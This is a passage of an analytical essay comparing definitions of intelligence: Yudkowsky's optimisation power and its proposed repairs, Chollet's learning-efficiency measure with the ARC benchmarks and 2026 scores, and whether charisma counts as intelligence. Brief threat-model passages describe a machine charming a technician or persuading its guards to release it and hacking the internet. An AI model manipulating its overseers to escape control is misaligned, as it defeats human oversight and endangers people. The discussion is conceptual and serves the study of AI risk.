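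"Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Yudkowsky compares it to bees building hives and beavers building dams, since neither species builds what the other does. A person who has watched both might build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He adds that Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table if he had been allowed to win by any means.

A program that could persuade anyone to do anything, but had no other skill, seems to fail for the same reason as Deep Blue. Its case is less clear, though, because the people it persuades can act in domains where it can't. It could persuade an engineer to design a bridge and a bank to pay for it. But it would need some understanding of those domains to use its social skill well. If it knew nothing about engineering, it might well hire the most confident applicant rather than the most capable one.

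Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to count domains. Haggling, comforting and teaching could be three domains or one. A commenter called Toby asked which domains the definition covered, since the No Free Lunch theorem suggests that it can't cover all of them. Yudkowsky has described the human domain as roughly the processes that are not too complicated in orderly universes. This presumably includes other people, but it gives them no particular weight. Legg and Hutter do give explicit weights, though these may be hard to defend.

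### Should resources count?

Yudkowsky's first suggestion for measuring efficiency was to divide an agent's bits of optimisation power by the resources it used. Legg and Hutter reject any such adjustment. If their hypothetical rat with human-level abilities had a brain a hundredth the size of ours, dividing by brain size would make it a hundred times as intelligent as we are.

Legg and Hutter also argue more generally that if limits on computing power are unavoidable, they already affect every real agent's results, so the definition doesn't need to include them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines it made possible were intelligent just because they used so much computation. Legg and Hutter still want AI researchers to pursue efficiency. Agents that learn from little data also score higher on their measure, because slow learners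 miss out on reward.

Dividing bits by operations has another problem, because bits are logarithmic. Yudkowsky imagines one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he says they may not be equally well designed. A random guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of hitting a 40-bit target, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind does no better than guessing. Matching the second mind by guessing would take about a trillion trillion operations.

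Yudkowsky admitted that the division was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Human engineers still rank above evolution, because they would do better with the resources it had. If two negotiators win the same contract, one in an afternoon and the other after a year of dinners, the faster one would presumably rank higher. Many pairs would have no ranking. A thermostat achieves only a few bits of optimisation, but it uses so little electricity that its ratio is very high. Leaving it unranked against a person seems better than calling it more intelligent for that reason.

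The partial ordering doesn't resolve the disagreement about the rat. The rat achieves as much as a person but with a smaller brain, so it is more intelligent under Yudkowsky's approach, whereas Legg and Hutter rate the two as equal. Legg and Hutter's view is closer here to how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence", but Yudkowsky's is more useful for predicting what would happen if someone gave the rat a bigger brain.

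### Hanson's objection about wealth and power

The economist Robin Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve improbable goals. If the negotiator's union is rich enough to strike for a year, she may get her 8 bits without much thought. Yudkowsky first replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. This doesn't fully answer Hanson, because money works in many domains. A billionaire can pay people to design a bridge, settle a strike and write a song.

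Dividing by resources was supposed to deal with this, but Hanson thought it made little sense. He suggested using what economists call a production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs and features. You can then ask how much the output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. For the negotiator, you would keep the union's funds, the deadline and the owner the same, send someone else in her place, and compare the contracts. Hanson accepted that it would be hard to group tasks and inputs sensibly, and to decide which inputs count as intelligence.

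Yudkowsky answered in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the production function also involves division, since it divides a small change in output by a small change in input. He had more serious doubts. Economists compare different inputs by market price, but somebody has to set those prices, and a society with stupid hedge funds will have bad valuations. Information is hard to count, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. An observer can't assume what a mind wants or how it ought to divide its memory and processing time. He also asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, since the data on the market value of IQ cover only humans.

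These replies show that economics has no ready-made scale for intelligence, and Yudkowsky left it to economists to propose something better. But Hanson seems right that a fair comparison has to hold the other inputs constant. Yudkowsky's partial ordering largely does this already, because it compares minds with the same resources.

Deciding what counts as a resource is still hard. Suppose the owner signs because he has trusted the negotiator for ten years. Her reputation functions as a resource in this week's talks, like money, but she earned it through social skill. If we gave her replacement the same reputation, we would leave ten years of her work out of the comparison.

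Bodies cause a similar difficulty. One commenter objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs makes him much less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man loses optimisation power, and that if he can still get his way without limbs he must be very intelligent. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* also argues that a measure of intelligence should leave out an agent's body, and that failing to do so leads to the idea that companies are already superintelligent. A commanding voice could count as part of the body or of social skill, which matters in the 2026 dispute over whether charisma is intelligence or power.

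Some results can't be credited to a single agent. Another commenter said he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island he could build only a litter. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant requires an economy and a history of science, and said this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than optimisers.

### The choice of outcomes and baseline

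Shane Legg argued in the discussion of *Optimization* that the size of the target is not enough to measure optimisation power. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the options form a smooth slope leading to the best one, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure or a misleading one.

Toby later gave an extreme example. One program has to output ten million identical bits, while another has to output ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a nice song. Only two strings solve the first problem, so it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. Far more strings count as nice songs, so the second program gets a lower score, even though writing a good song is hard and a few lines of code can solve the first problem.

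Yudkowsky replied that the first problem looks easy because we immediately see a short program that solves it. A mind that could only try random strings and learn whether each was right would find it harder than the song. He distinguished between how hard a problem feels, how much optimisation power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence that takes. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the machine still had to find good moves in every game.

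Legg said that he already knew this and that it didn't fix the measure. His objection was that Yudkowsky had offered the number of bits as a way to quantify the power of a mind, but a simple program could get a massive score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg seems to be right. Given Yudkowsky's distinctions, the number of bits can still describe what happened, but we can infer little about the mind from it until we know how efficient and general the mind is.

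The number of bits can also change if the same possibilities are divided into outcomes differently. Suppose the union's lawyers split each of the 1,020 worse contracts into sixteen versions, according to how it might fail, but list each of the best four only once. There are now 16,324 outcomes, and the negotiator's contract scores almost 12 bits instead of 8.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), by the LessWrong contributor mattmacdermott, uses a version that avoids this problem by replacing the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score is the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. When the lawyers split a contract into sixteen versions, the versions' probabilities add up to the original contract's, so the negotiator's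 score stays at 8 bits.

Somebody still has to choose the default, and the score depends on that choice. If the union would otherwise have sent a colleague who gets a contract this good half the time, the negotiator's result is worth only 1 bit. If the default is someone hitting keys at random, even typing "good morning" is worth about 57 bits, because the chance of producing it on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar is one in 27¹².

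Yudkowsky noticed that people use their own abilities as a baseline without realising it. A solution that would be very hard for a chimpanzee or a snail to find can look obvious to a person, who then gives no credit for it. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. This habit probably affects judgements of social skill more than most, because adults hold ordinary conversations without apparent effort. People therefore give little credit to a machine that merely keeps a conversation going, even though it would score very high against a baseline of random letters.

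A commenter on the 2023 post argued that choosing the default is essentially the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a sensible default has to reflect where the agent is. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. The score is therefore a good measure of impact but a very poor measure of the ability of the person pressing the button.

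### Measuring how much better an outcome is

A ranking shows which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. Yudkowsky mentions a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If it is equally likely to be in either position, setting it correctly counts as 1 bit of optimisation, the same as for a switch that determines whether someone gets tea or coffee.

Gambles make this worse. Suppose there are four equally likely contracts, worth 0, 90, 91 and 100 to the union. They score 0, 0.4, 1 and 2 bits respectively. A careful negotiator who always gets the contract worth 90 scores 0.4 bits. A reckless one who gets the best contract half the time and the worst the other half averages 1 bit. The reckless negotiator scores more than twice as much, although the union's average gain falls from 90 to 50.

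A utility function would help, because it gives each outcome a number that reflects how the agent trades off risks. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A measure of optimisation power that uses them must therefore give the same score when all the utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes two repairs. The first measures every utility from the worst outcome and calculates what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but the score now depends on the worst outcome included, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The second uses a result by John Wentworth that turns maximising expected utility into minimising the length of a description,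 which gives a score in bits. However, each extra bit equals one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the score.

A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), sets out what a good measure should do. It compares the default distribution with the distribution that results from the agent's action, and lists six formal conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly.
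2. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to all the utilities doesn't change it either.
4. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
6. The score for a gamble is the average of the scores for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

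A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be interesting and not weird. Above all, it should provide insights that are hard to get from utilities directly, as Shannon's measure of information did for probabilities.

The post then proves that a measure satisfies the six formal conditions only if it is the rise in expected utility over the default, in units that may depend on the default and the utilities. Suppose that contracts range from 0 to 100, the default average is 40, and the negotiator's average is 70. If the unit is the gap between the worst and best contracts, she scores 0.3, which is reasonable but only restates her 30-point improvement in the average. The theorem doesn't strictly rule out an interesting measure, since "interesting" has no formal definition and a cleverer choice of units might reveal something. The post calls the theorem moderately strong evidence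 that the six conditions are incompatible with the seventh.

Yudkowsky's measure passes the two tests about the scale of the utilities and the one about averaging, and fails the other three. Higher expected utility can come with fewer bits, as in the case of the reckless negotiator. The measure also gives a positive score for doing nothing. If the union let a lottery choose among the 1,024 contracts, it would average about 1.4 bits, because the lottery would sometimes pick a good one.

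The researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the averaging condition. He defines disturbance as how far an action moves the probabilities away from the default, whether or not anyone likes the result. The amount of optimisation is the least disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. The post measures disturbance using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, in bits, of how much one distribution differs from another.

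Suppose that four of the 1,024 contracts are equally good and the rest are equally worthless. If the negotiator guarantees one particular good contract, she causes 10 bits of disturbance. Spreading the probability evenly over all four would have been just as good for her and caused only 8 bits, so the other 2 were unnecessary and she scores 8 bits, which matches Yudkowsky's answer. If she has only a 50% chance of getting a good contract, she scores about 3 bits, and if she leaves the default unchanged, she scores zero.

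Garrabrant's measure seems the most promising of these repairs, and it meets the other five formal conditions if given a similar term for making things worse. A commenter doubted two of the conditions, arguing that robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may earn less than a menial job, but it isn't obvious that it takes less optimisation power. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. A single score for social skill would also have to choose between difficulty and benefit, since winning over a hostile stranger is hard even when it brings no benefit.

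None of these measures has become standard. Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of optimisation, says the terminology has not settled. Dovetail keeps bits as the unit but defines optimisation power as optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers complained that his "power" did not account for time or the number of attempts.

### Predicting and steering

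In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems* (Matthan, 2025) gives everyday examples. We predict when we expect the sun to rise in the east, and we steer when we follow directions to a place.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference further in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book. Minds that are very good at predicting will tend to make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against, but minds that are very good at steering will often steer towards different destinations. The negotiator and the owner's lawyer may agree on exactly which terms the owner would accept and still try to steer him in opposite directions.

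To calculate optimisation power, you first need to know or infer the agent's preferences. If prediction is a separate part of intelligence, you can assess it without knowing what the agent wants. But the new description has no units or baseline. It also provides no way to weigh prediction against steering, so it can't settle whether a brilliant forecaster who never gets anything done is more intelligent than a mediocre one who always gets her way.

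This description helps separate two parts of social skill. In the model of emotional intelligence from the first section, perceiving and understanding emotions are mostly prediction, while managing them is mostly steering. A person might know why an angry audience is about to walk out but not know how to stop them. Both abilities count as intelligence on this description, which doesn't restrict steering to physical objects.

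Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book, complains that the definition of intelligence covertly assumes the book's conclusion that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The complaint is partly fair. If intelligence includes steering the world, a more intelligent machine is by definition better at achieving its goals, and a reader who had been thinking of exam results might accept this without noticing. But the book's conclusion also depends on which outcomes a machine will steer toward and whether anyone can build one that steers well, and neither follows from the definition.

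Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the word "intelligence" hardly matters for judging danger. If a machine hacks into the internet and goes on to kill everyone, the outcome is the same whether or not it was "really intelligent". The same would be true if it got online by charming a technician into connecting it.

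## Chollet's definition by efficiency in learning new skills

Yudkowsky wanted to account for the resources an agent uses but never settled on how. François Chollet's definition concentrates on one resource, information. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that nobody prepared it for. By this definition, a system that learns to negotiate from a few conversations is more intelligent than one that needs thousands to reach the same level of skill.

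### How developers can buy skill

Skill at chess is a sign of general ability in a person, but Chollet argues that it isn't in a machine. A person who plays well must have learned to, and whatever let her learn chess would have let her learn many other things. Deep Blue's engineers did the thinking and wrote down the result, so he considers such a program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a mathematical proof.

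A system can gain skill from built-in knowledge or from training on huge amounts of data. For example, a program could store game positions with a good move for each. Given a new position, it would find the most similar stored one and copy the move. With enough stored positions it could beat any video game, but it would be no better at anything else.

Chollet's main example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A strong human player can usually do well with a new character on the first try.

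People who work on AI sometimes complain that critics move the goalposts by deciding, each time a machine masters a task, that the task never required intelligence. Chollet thinks the critics have a point, because a chess program is the product of the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

### The parts of the definition

Chollet's full formula is long, but each task contributes roughly this much:

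value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen scope of tasks. If its training on a task succeeds only some of the time, that task contributes correspondingly less.

To measure the quantities other than value and skill, Chollet starts from the shortest program that does the task well enough. The program's length is a Kolmogorov complexity, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it cannot be calculated exactly.

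**Priors** are the share of that program the system already has when training starts. Knowing a great deal about irrelevant subjects barely lowers a system's score.

**Experience** is the useful new information that training offers the system, as a proportion of the program's length. Repeated information counts again only if the system has not yet learned it.

**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the program still missing given the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice. The difficulty is zero, and so is the task's contribution, when practice covers everything in the test or when the developers have built in the whole solution.

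Chollet gives an example of why fitting the training examples perfectly may not be enough. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are "yes", but this rule fails on the test case, −0.1, which is also a "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the answer of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter's weights reward agents for favouring simple explanations, but Chollet worries that the simplest program that fits past examples may leave out information needed later.

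The scope is the set of tasks that matter, and each task's value is how much it matters. Chollet calls these values subjective, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for every possible agent. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so we could calculate a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

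Chollet therefore wants to measure AI against human intelligence, on tasks that are relevant to humans. Leaving out social tasks would be odd, since people spend so much of their lives dealing with one another. But the formula doesn't fix how much weight social tasks get, so somebody has to choose it.

### Ten practice conversations or 10,000

Suppose two systems reach the same score in a negotiation test, one after 10 practice conversations and the other after 10,000. The shortest program that negotiates this well is 1,000 bits long, and each system starts with 200 of those bits. Each conversation contains about 30 useful bits. The quick system absorbs them, but the slow one learns so little from each conversation that the next still contains about 30 bits it can use. For simplicity, let value and skill both be 1 and generalisation difficulty be 0.5.

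| | Quick system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|
| Practice conversations | 10 | 10,000 |
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 300 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 1 | 0.0017 |

On this task the quick system is about 600 times as intelligent as the slow one. The real gap would probably be larger, because after 10,000 conversations the test would contain fewer surprises for the slow system, which lowers its generalisation difficulty.

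An outcome-based test would give the finished systems equal scores. Legg and Hutter's formula would give the quick system a higher score if the systems practised in the environment used for scoring, because the slow one would miss rewards while it learned. The quick system would not have this advantage if the developers had trained both systems beforehand.

The number of conversations can also be a misleading measure of learning speed. If the quick system is a language model that has already read a million transcripts of labour disputes, its ten conversations are weak evidence of how fast it learns. Chollet recognises that prior knowledge is generally impractical to quantify in full, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors. The systems also have to reach the same level of skill, because otherwise the comparison would favour one that learned quickly but negotiated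 poorly.

A union choosing between these systems has little reason to care how they learned. *The nature of intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the purpose of intelligence as guiding decisions that improve outcomes relative to an agent's goals, and both systems do that equally well here. Chollet himself accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if you only want the system to do the task exactly as specified. Needing a lot of practice may also matter less for a machine, because its developers could run thousands of conversations at once and then copy the trained system as often as they liked.

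A defender of outcome-based definitions can also argue that Chollet's formula gives a strange result. If a system gains useful knowledge and nothing else changes, its score falls, even though it can do everything it could do before and perhaps more. An outcome-based definition can still account for learning, because it measures success in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and a fast learner will succeed in more of them.

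Chollet's definition works better when the job changes. Suppose the factory passes to a family firm from a country where nobody names a price at the first meeting. The fast learner may need another ten conversations to adapt, while the slow learner may need thousands, and the strike could begin before it has learned enough. Anyone who had tested both systems only on familiar disputes would have expected them to do equally well.

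The outcome-based view seems right about what a trained system can do now, which is what matters to the union and to anyone worried about being manipulated. Efficiency is more informative for predicting how a system will cope with something new. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a dialogue about his proposal, similarly expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence.

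### The ARC tests and the priors they assume

Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), which consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids on average, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three attempts to draw the result. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

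The puzzles use no words, letters or pictures of real things, because a machine might lack the knowledge to interpret them. They do assume some knowledge that people seem to have from birth. Chollet takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect one another by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
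- Small quantities can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

People tend to see a chase when one dot follows another across a screen. ARC's grids don't move, but a person may understand a puzzle more easily by imagining that a line is trying to reach a target and turns whenever something blocks it. Chollet thought that assuming such goals would probably help with ARC but might not be strictly necessary.

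Chollet also lists innate social intuition among human priors, including theory of mind, the capacity to infer what others believe, want and intend. Because this intuition is part of what a system starts with, his measure has to control for it, just as it controls for built-in knowledge of chess. Suppose two people become equally good negotiators after the same amount of practice, but one was born with a much better feel for other people's intentions. Chollet's definition rates the one without that advantage as more intelligent on that task. Many people would say the reverse, and would count the gift itself as social intelligence.

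### Can a test without people measure general ability?

The negotiator's work depends on language, customs and another person who responds, and ARC includes none of these. Chollet deliberately left out acquired knowledge. He argues that a system that can learn efficiently in a domain should easily pick up its skills, so a test of general ability should measure learning rather than skills.

He also predicted that a machine able to solve ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. His evidence was that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict how well they do at cognitive tasks in general. But he called the prediction highly speculative and compared it to the 1970s hope that progress on chess would bring progress on a range of broad mental abilities. He listed the lack of evidence about what ARC scores predict among the test's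 weaknesses.

Evidence from people only weakly supports conclusions about machines, for a reason Chollet himself gives. Skill at chess indicates general ability in a person because of how people acquire it, and the same could be true of skill at grid puzzles. A machine might learn puzzles as fast as we do and still be slow to learn about people, particularly if it lacks the social intuitions that children start with.

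This is a problem with ARC more than with the definition. Chollet suggested turning video games into tests of intelligence by training a system on one game and measuring how much experience it needs to master variants its developers have never seen. One could do the same with negotiation, by inventing bargaining customs that no system has encountered and counting how many conversations a system needs to learn them.

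### How far current systems have come

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2. Its tasks have the same format as those in ARC-AGI-1 but need longer chains of reasoning, and an average task takes a person about five minutes instead of thirty seconds. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI (2026)* reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%. Among commercial systems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% by repeatedly revising its answers. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

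Some of that progress may come from extensive training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the ones that work, millions of times over. In *ARC-AGI-3 (2026)*, the foundation says it believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each number stood for, but the model's reasoning used the right colours.

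ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. Designers may assume that players recognise agents, and at least one game has guards and moving patrols.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, which makes it a fairly direct measure of experience in Chollet's sense. The foundation divides a human baseline by the AI's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Thinking between moves does not count as an action, so the score does not account for the use of computing resources that concerned Yudkowsky.

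The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it, not that a typical person could finish them all.

These are scores on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation does not publish:

| Date in 2026 | System | Test conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official set-up at launch | 0.5% |
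| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official set-up | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official set-up | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which TNW itself had published, because the scores come from different set-ups. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, still a very large rise in six months.

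It isn't obvious which set-up is fairer, though. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 38.3% with settings that kept its reasoning and compressed its history (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Chollet responded that general-purpose settings are acceptable if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. That seems reasonable, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

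ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that with the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Learning to play them is very different from learning to understand other people's motives.

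The scores also leave out prior knowledge, which is half of the denominator in Chollet's formula. Counting actions measures only a system's experience during the game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that training on similar puzzles could explain part of its gain. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results fit Ning's suspicion of specialised training, though the test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

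### Gignac and Szodorai's definition by novel goals

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, also make novelty part of the definition. They define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes, and they define artificial intelligence similarly. Unlike Chollet, they measure how well a system can perform rather than how little information it needs to reach that performance.

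An ordinary pay dispute isn't a novel goal for a system that has practised on 10,000 conversations, so settling one shows expertise. To compare that system's intelligence with the quick system's, you would give both a kind of dispute that neither had seen and check which got the better result. This avoids measuring everything each system knew beforehand, but someone still has to decide how different a dispute must be to count as novel.

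Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that the evidence supported "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken that conclusion to the extent that the games were new to the systems that played them.

For practical testing, they require a standardised task with answers that can be scored as objectively correct. Tests of emotional skill may not meet this requirement, since Petrides and Mavroveli deny that questions about emotional experience have properly correct answers. A negotiation could meet it more easily, because anyone can check whether the owner signed and on what terms.

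## Whether charisma is part of intelligence

Charisma is the ability to attract people and win them over. Charismatic people get much of what they want, so defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals seems bound to include charisma. Some people find this obviously right, while others think the definition is flawed because it appears to rank presidents and dictators above physicists.

### The argument from the brain

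In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky complained that people hear the word "intelligence" and think of book smarts. They picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who couldn't survive outside a university. They say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". His own archetype of intelligence was a human compared with other animals.

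Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another online supplement to their 2025 book. They agree that many of the most successful people are charismatic politicians, executives and pop stars, and that nerds don't run the world. But they use "intelligence" for whatever separates humans from mice, including the ability to walk on the moon, move a crowd to tears and aim a rifle.

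Written out in steps, the argument looks something like this:

1. Charisma results from processes in the brain.
2. It helps people achieve their goals in many kinds of situation.
3. Anything the brain does that helps people achieve their goals in many kinds of situation is part of intelligence.
4. So charisma is part of intelligence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives social skill similar importance without needing the third step. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists social manipulation, hacking and technology research among six capabilities that could give a machine an overwhelming advantage. A machine skilled at social manipulation could recruit human supporters or persuade its guards to let it out. Bostrom's argument works whether or not manipulation is part of intelligence by definition, as long as a sufficiently intelligent machine could become good at it.

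One reader of the 2007 essay replied, "As if everything that takes place in the brain is intelligence?" The brain also keeps us breathing and gives us migraines, so the first step can't support the conclusion without the third. The third step is just the definition by goals, restricted to brains. Without that restriction, charisma would count as intelligence even if the kidneys produced it.

The remark about kidneys does establish that if charisma is a kind of information processing, there is no obvious reason why a machine couldn't have it. That may be all Yudkowsky needed, since his essay was about whether AI could be powerful.

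The first step is also only partly true. Height, good looks and a deep voice all help a person charm others, and none of them is a process in the brain. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an essay on LessWrong, claims more cautiously that a decent share of the skills we call charm are mainly a type of social intelligence. You could roughly estimate that share by having the negotiator work by text message under a false name, since any influence she still had would not come from her face, voice or reputation.

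A bigger difficulty is that the third step also counts patience, courage and freedom from stage fright as part of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they say they mean "the whole package". But then taking a pill for nerves before a speech could make a person more intelligent, which isn't how most people use the word.

A narrower definition would count only working out how to reach a goal. Bostrom proposed something like this elsewhere, when he wrote that intelligence roughly corresponds to the capacity for instrumental reasoning. By that standard, the negotiator shows intelligence when she works out that a frightened owner needs a private meeting, but a baby whose smile gets it fed does not, because it hasn't worked anything out. Most adult charm lies somewhere between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that charismatic people needn't have conscious control over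 what makes them charismatic. It would be unfair to exclude charm for that reason alone, since people also understand sentences without knowing how they do it.

Comparing species can't show which abilities belong together. Another reader of the 2007 essay observed that humans beat most animals at throwing stones and at running long distances, which depends on sweat. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a 2026 Notes from the Circus essay, similarly criticises Bostrom's comparison between humanity's power over gorillas and a machine's possible power over us. It argues that the comparison makes us picture ourselves as helpless but doesn't establish which capacities would make us so. This seems right about charisma. People are better than mice at both engineering and persuasion, but it doesn't follow that a machine that beats people at engineering will also beat them at persuasion.

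The psychologist Steven Pinker made a broader version of this complaint, objecting that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to people to machines. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his argument depends on nothing more complicated. This is enough to predict that AI will keep improving, but a forecast about charisma also requires evidence that charisma improves along with everything else.

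### Predicting people with a brain like theirs

Yudkowsky's essay *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) could support a case against counting charisma as general intelligence, although he doesn't use it that way. He argues that nobody could work out a human brain from scratch, the way physicists worked out gravity, because it is too complicated for anyone to hit on a good hypothesis in one lifetime. But each of us has a very similar brain of our own, and we can predict another person's behaviour by making our brain act roughly as theirs does.

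Yudkowsky calls this empathy. He uses "sympathy" only for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when they hurt. Sympathy affects what you want as well as what you predict.

Philosophers call the general idea simulation theory. Its rival is "theory theory", which, according to the encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory*, holds that people use a naive psychological theory to infer one another's mental states from behaviour and circumstances.

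Suppose the negotiator wonders how the factory owner will take a public ultimatum. She imagines receiving one herself, feels a flash of anger, and decides to make her demand in private, all without needing a theory of pride. The engineer can't use this shortcut to predict when a bridge will buckle, because she can't learn how a bridge behaves by imagining herself in its place.

If much of social skill works like this, it could be domain-specific, because it depends on a ready-made model of the other person that is good only because the two brains are alike. A critic can conclude that an orator who moves a crowd to tears is skilled at using a human brain to understand and influence other humans, which is an impressive ability but not a general one.

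This critique has two problems. The first is that people are not all alike. If the negotiator loves public praise and the owner hates it, simulation will mislead her until she notices how he reacts and corrects her guess. That correction is ordinary learning from evidence, which could transfer to other subjects.

The second is that everyone has a human brain to use as a model. Simulation can explain why people are generally better at predicting each other than the weather, but by itself it doesn't explain why some people are so much more charismatic than others. The difference might come from closer attention, more practice, a better memory for faces or a stronger wish to be liked. Some of these are much more general than others, and the argument about simulation gives no way to tell which matters most.

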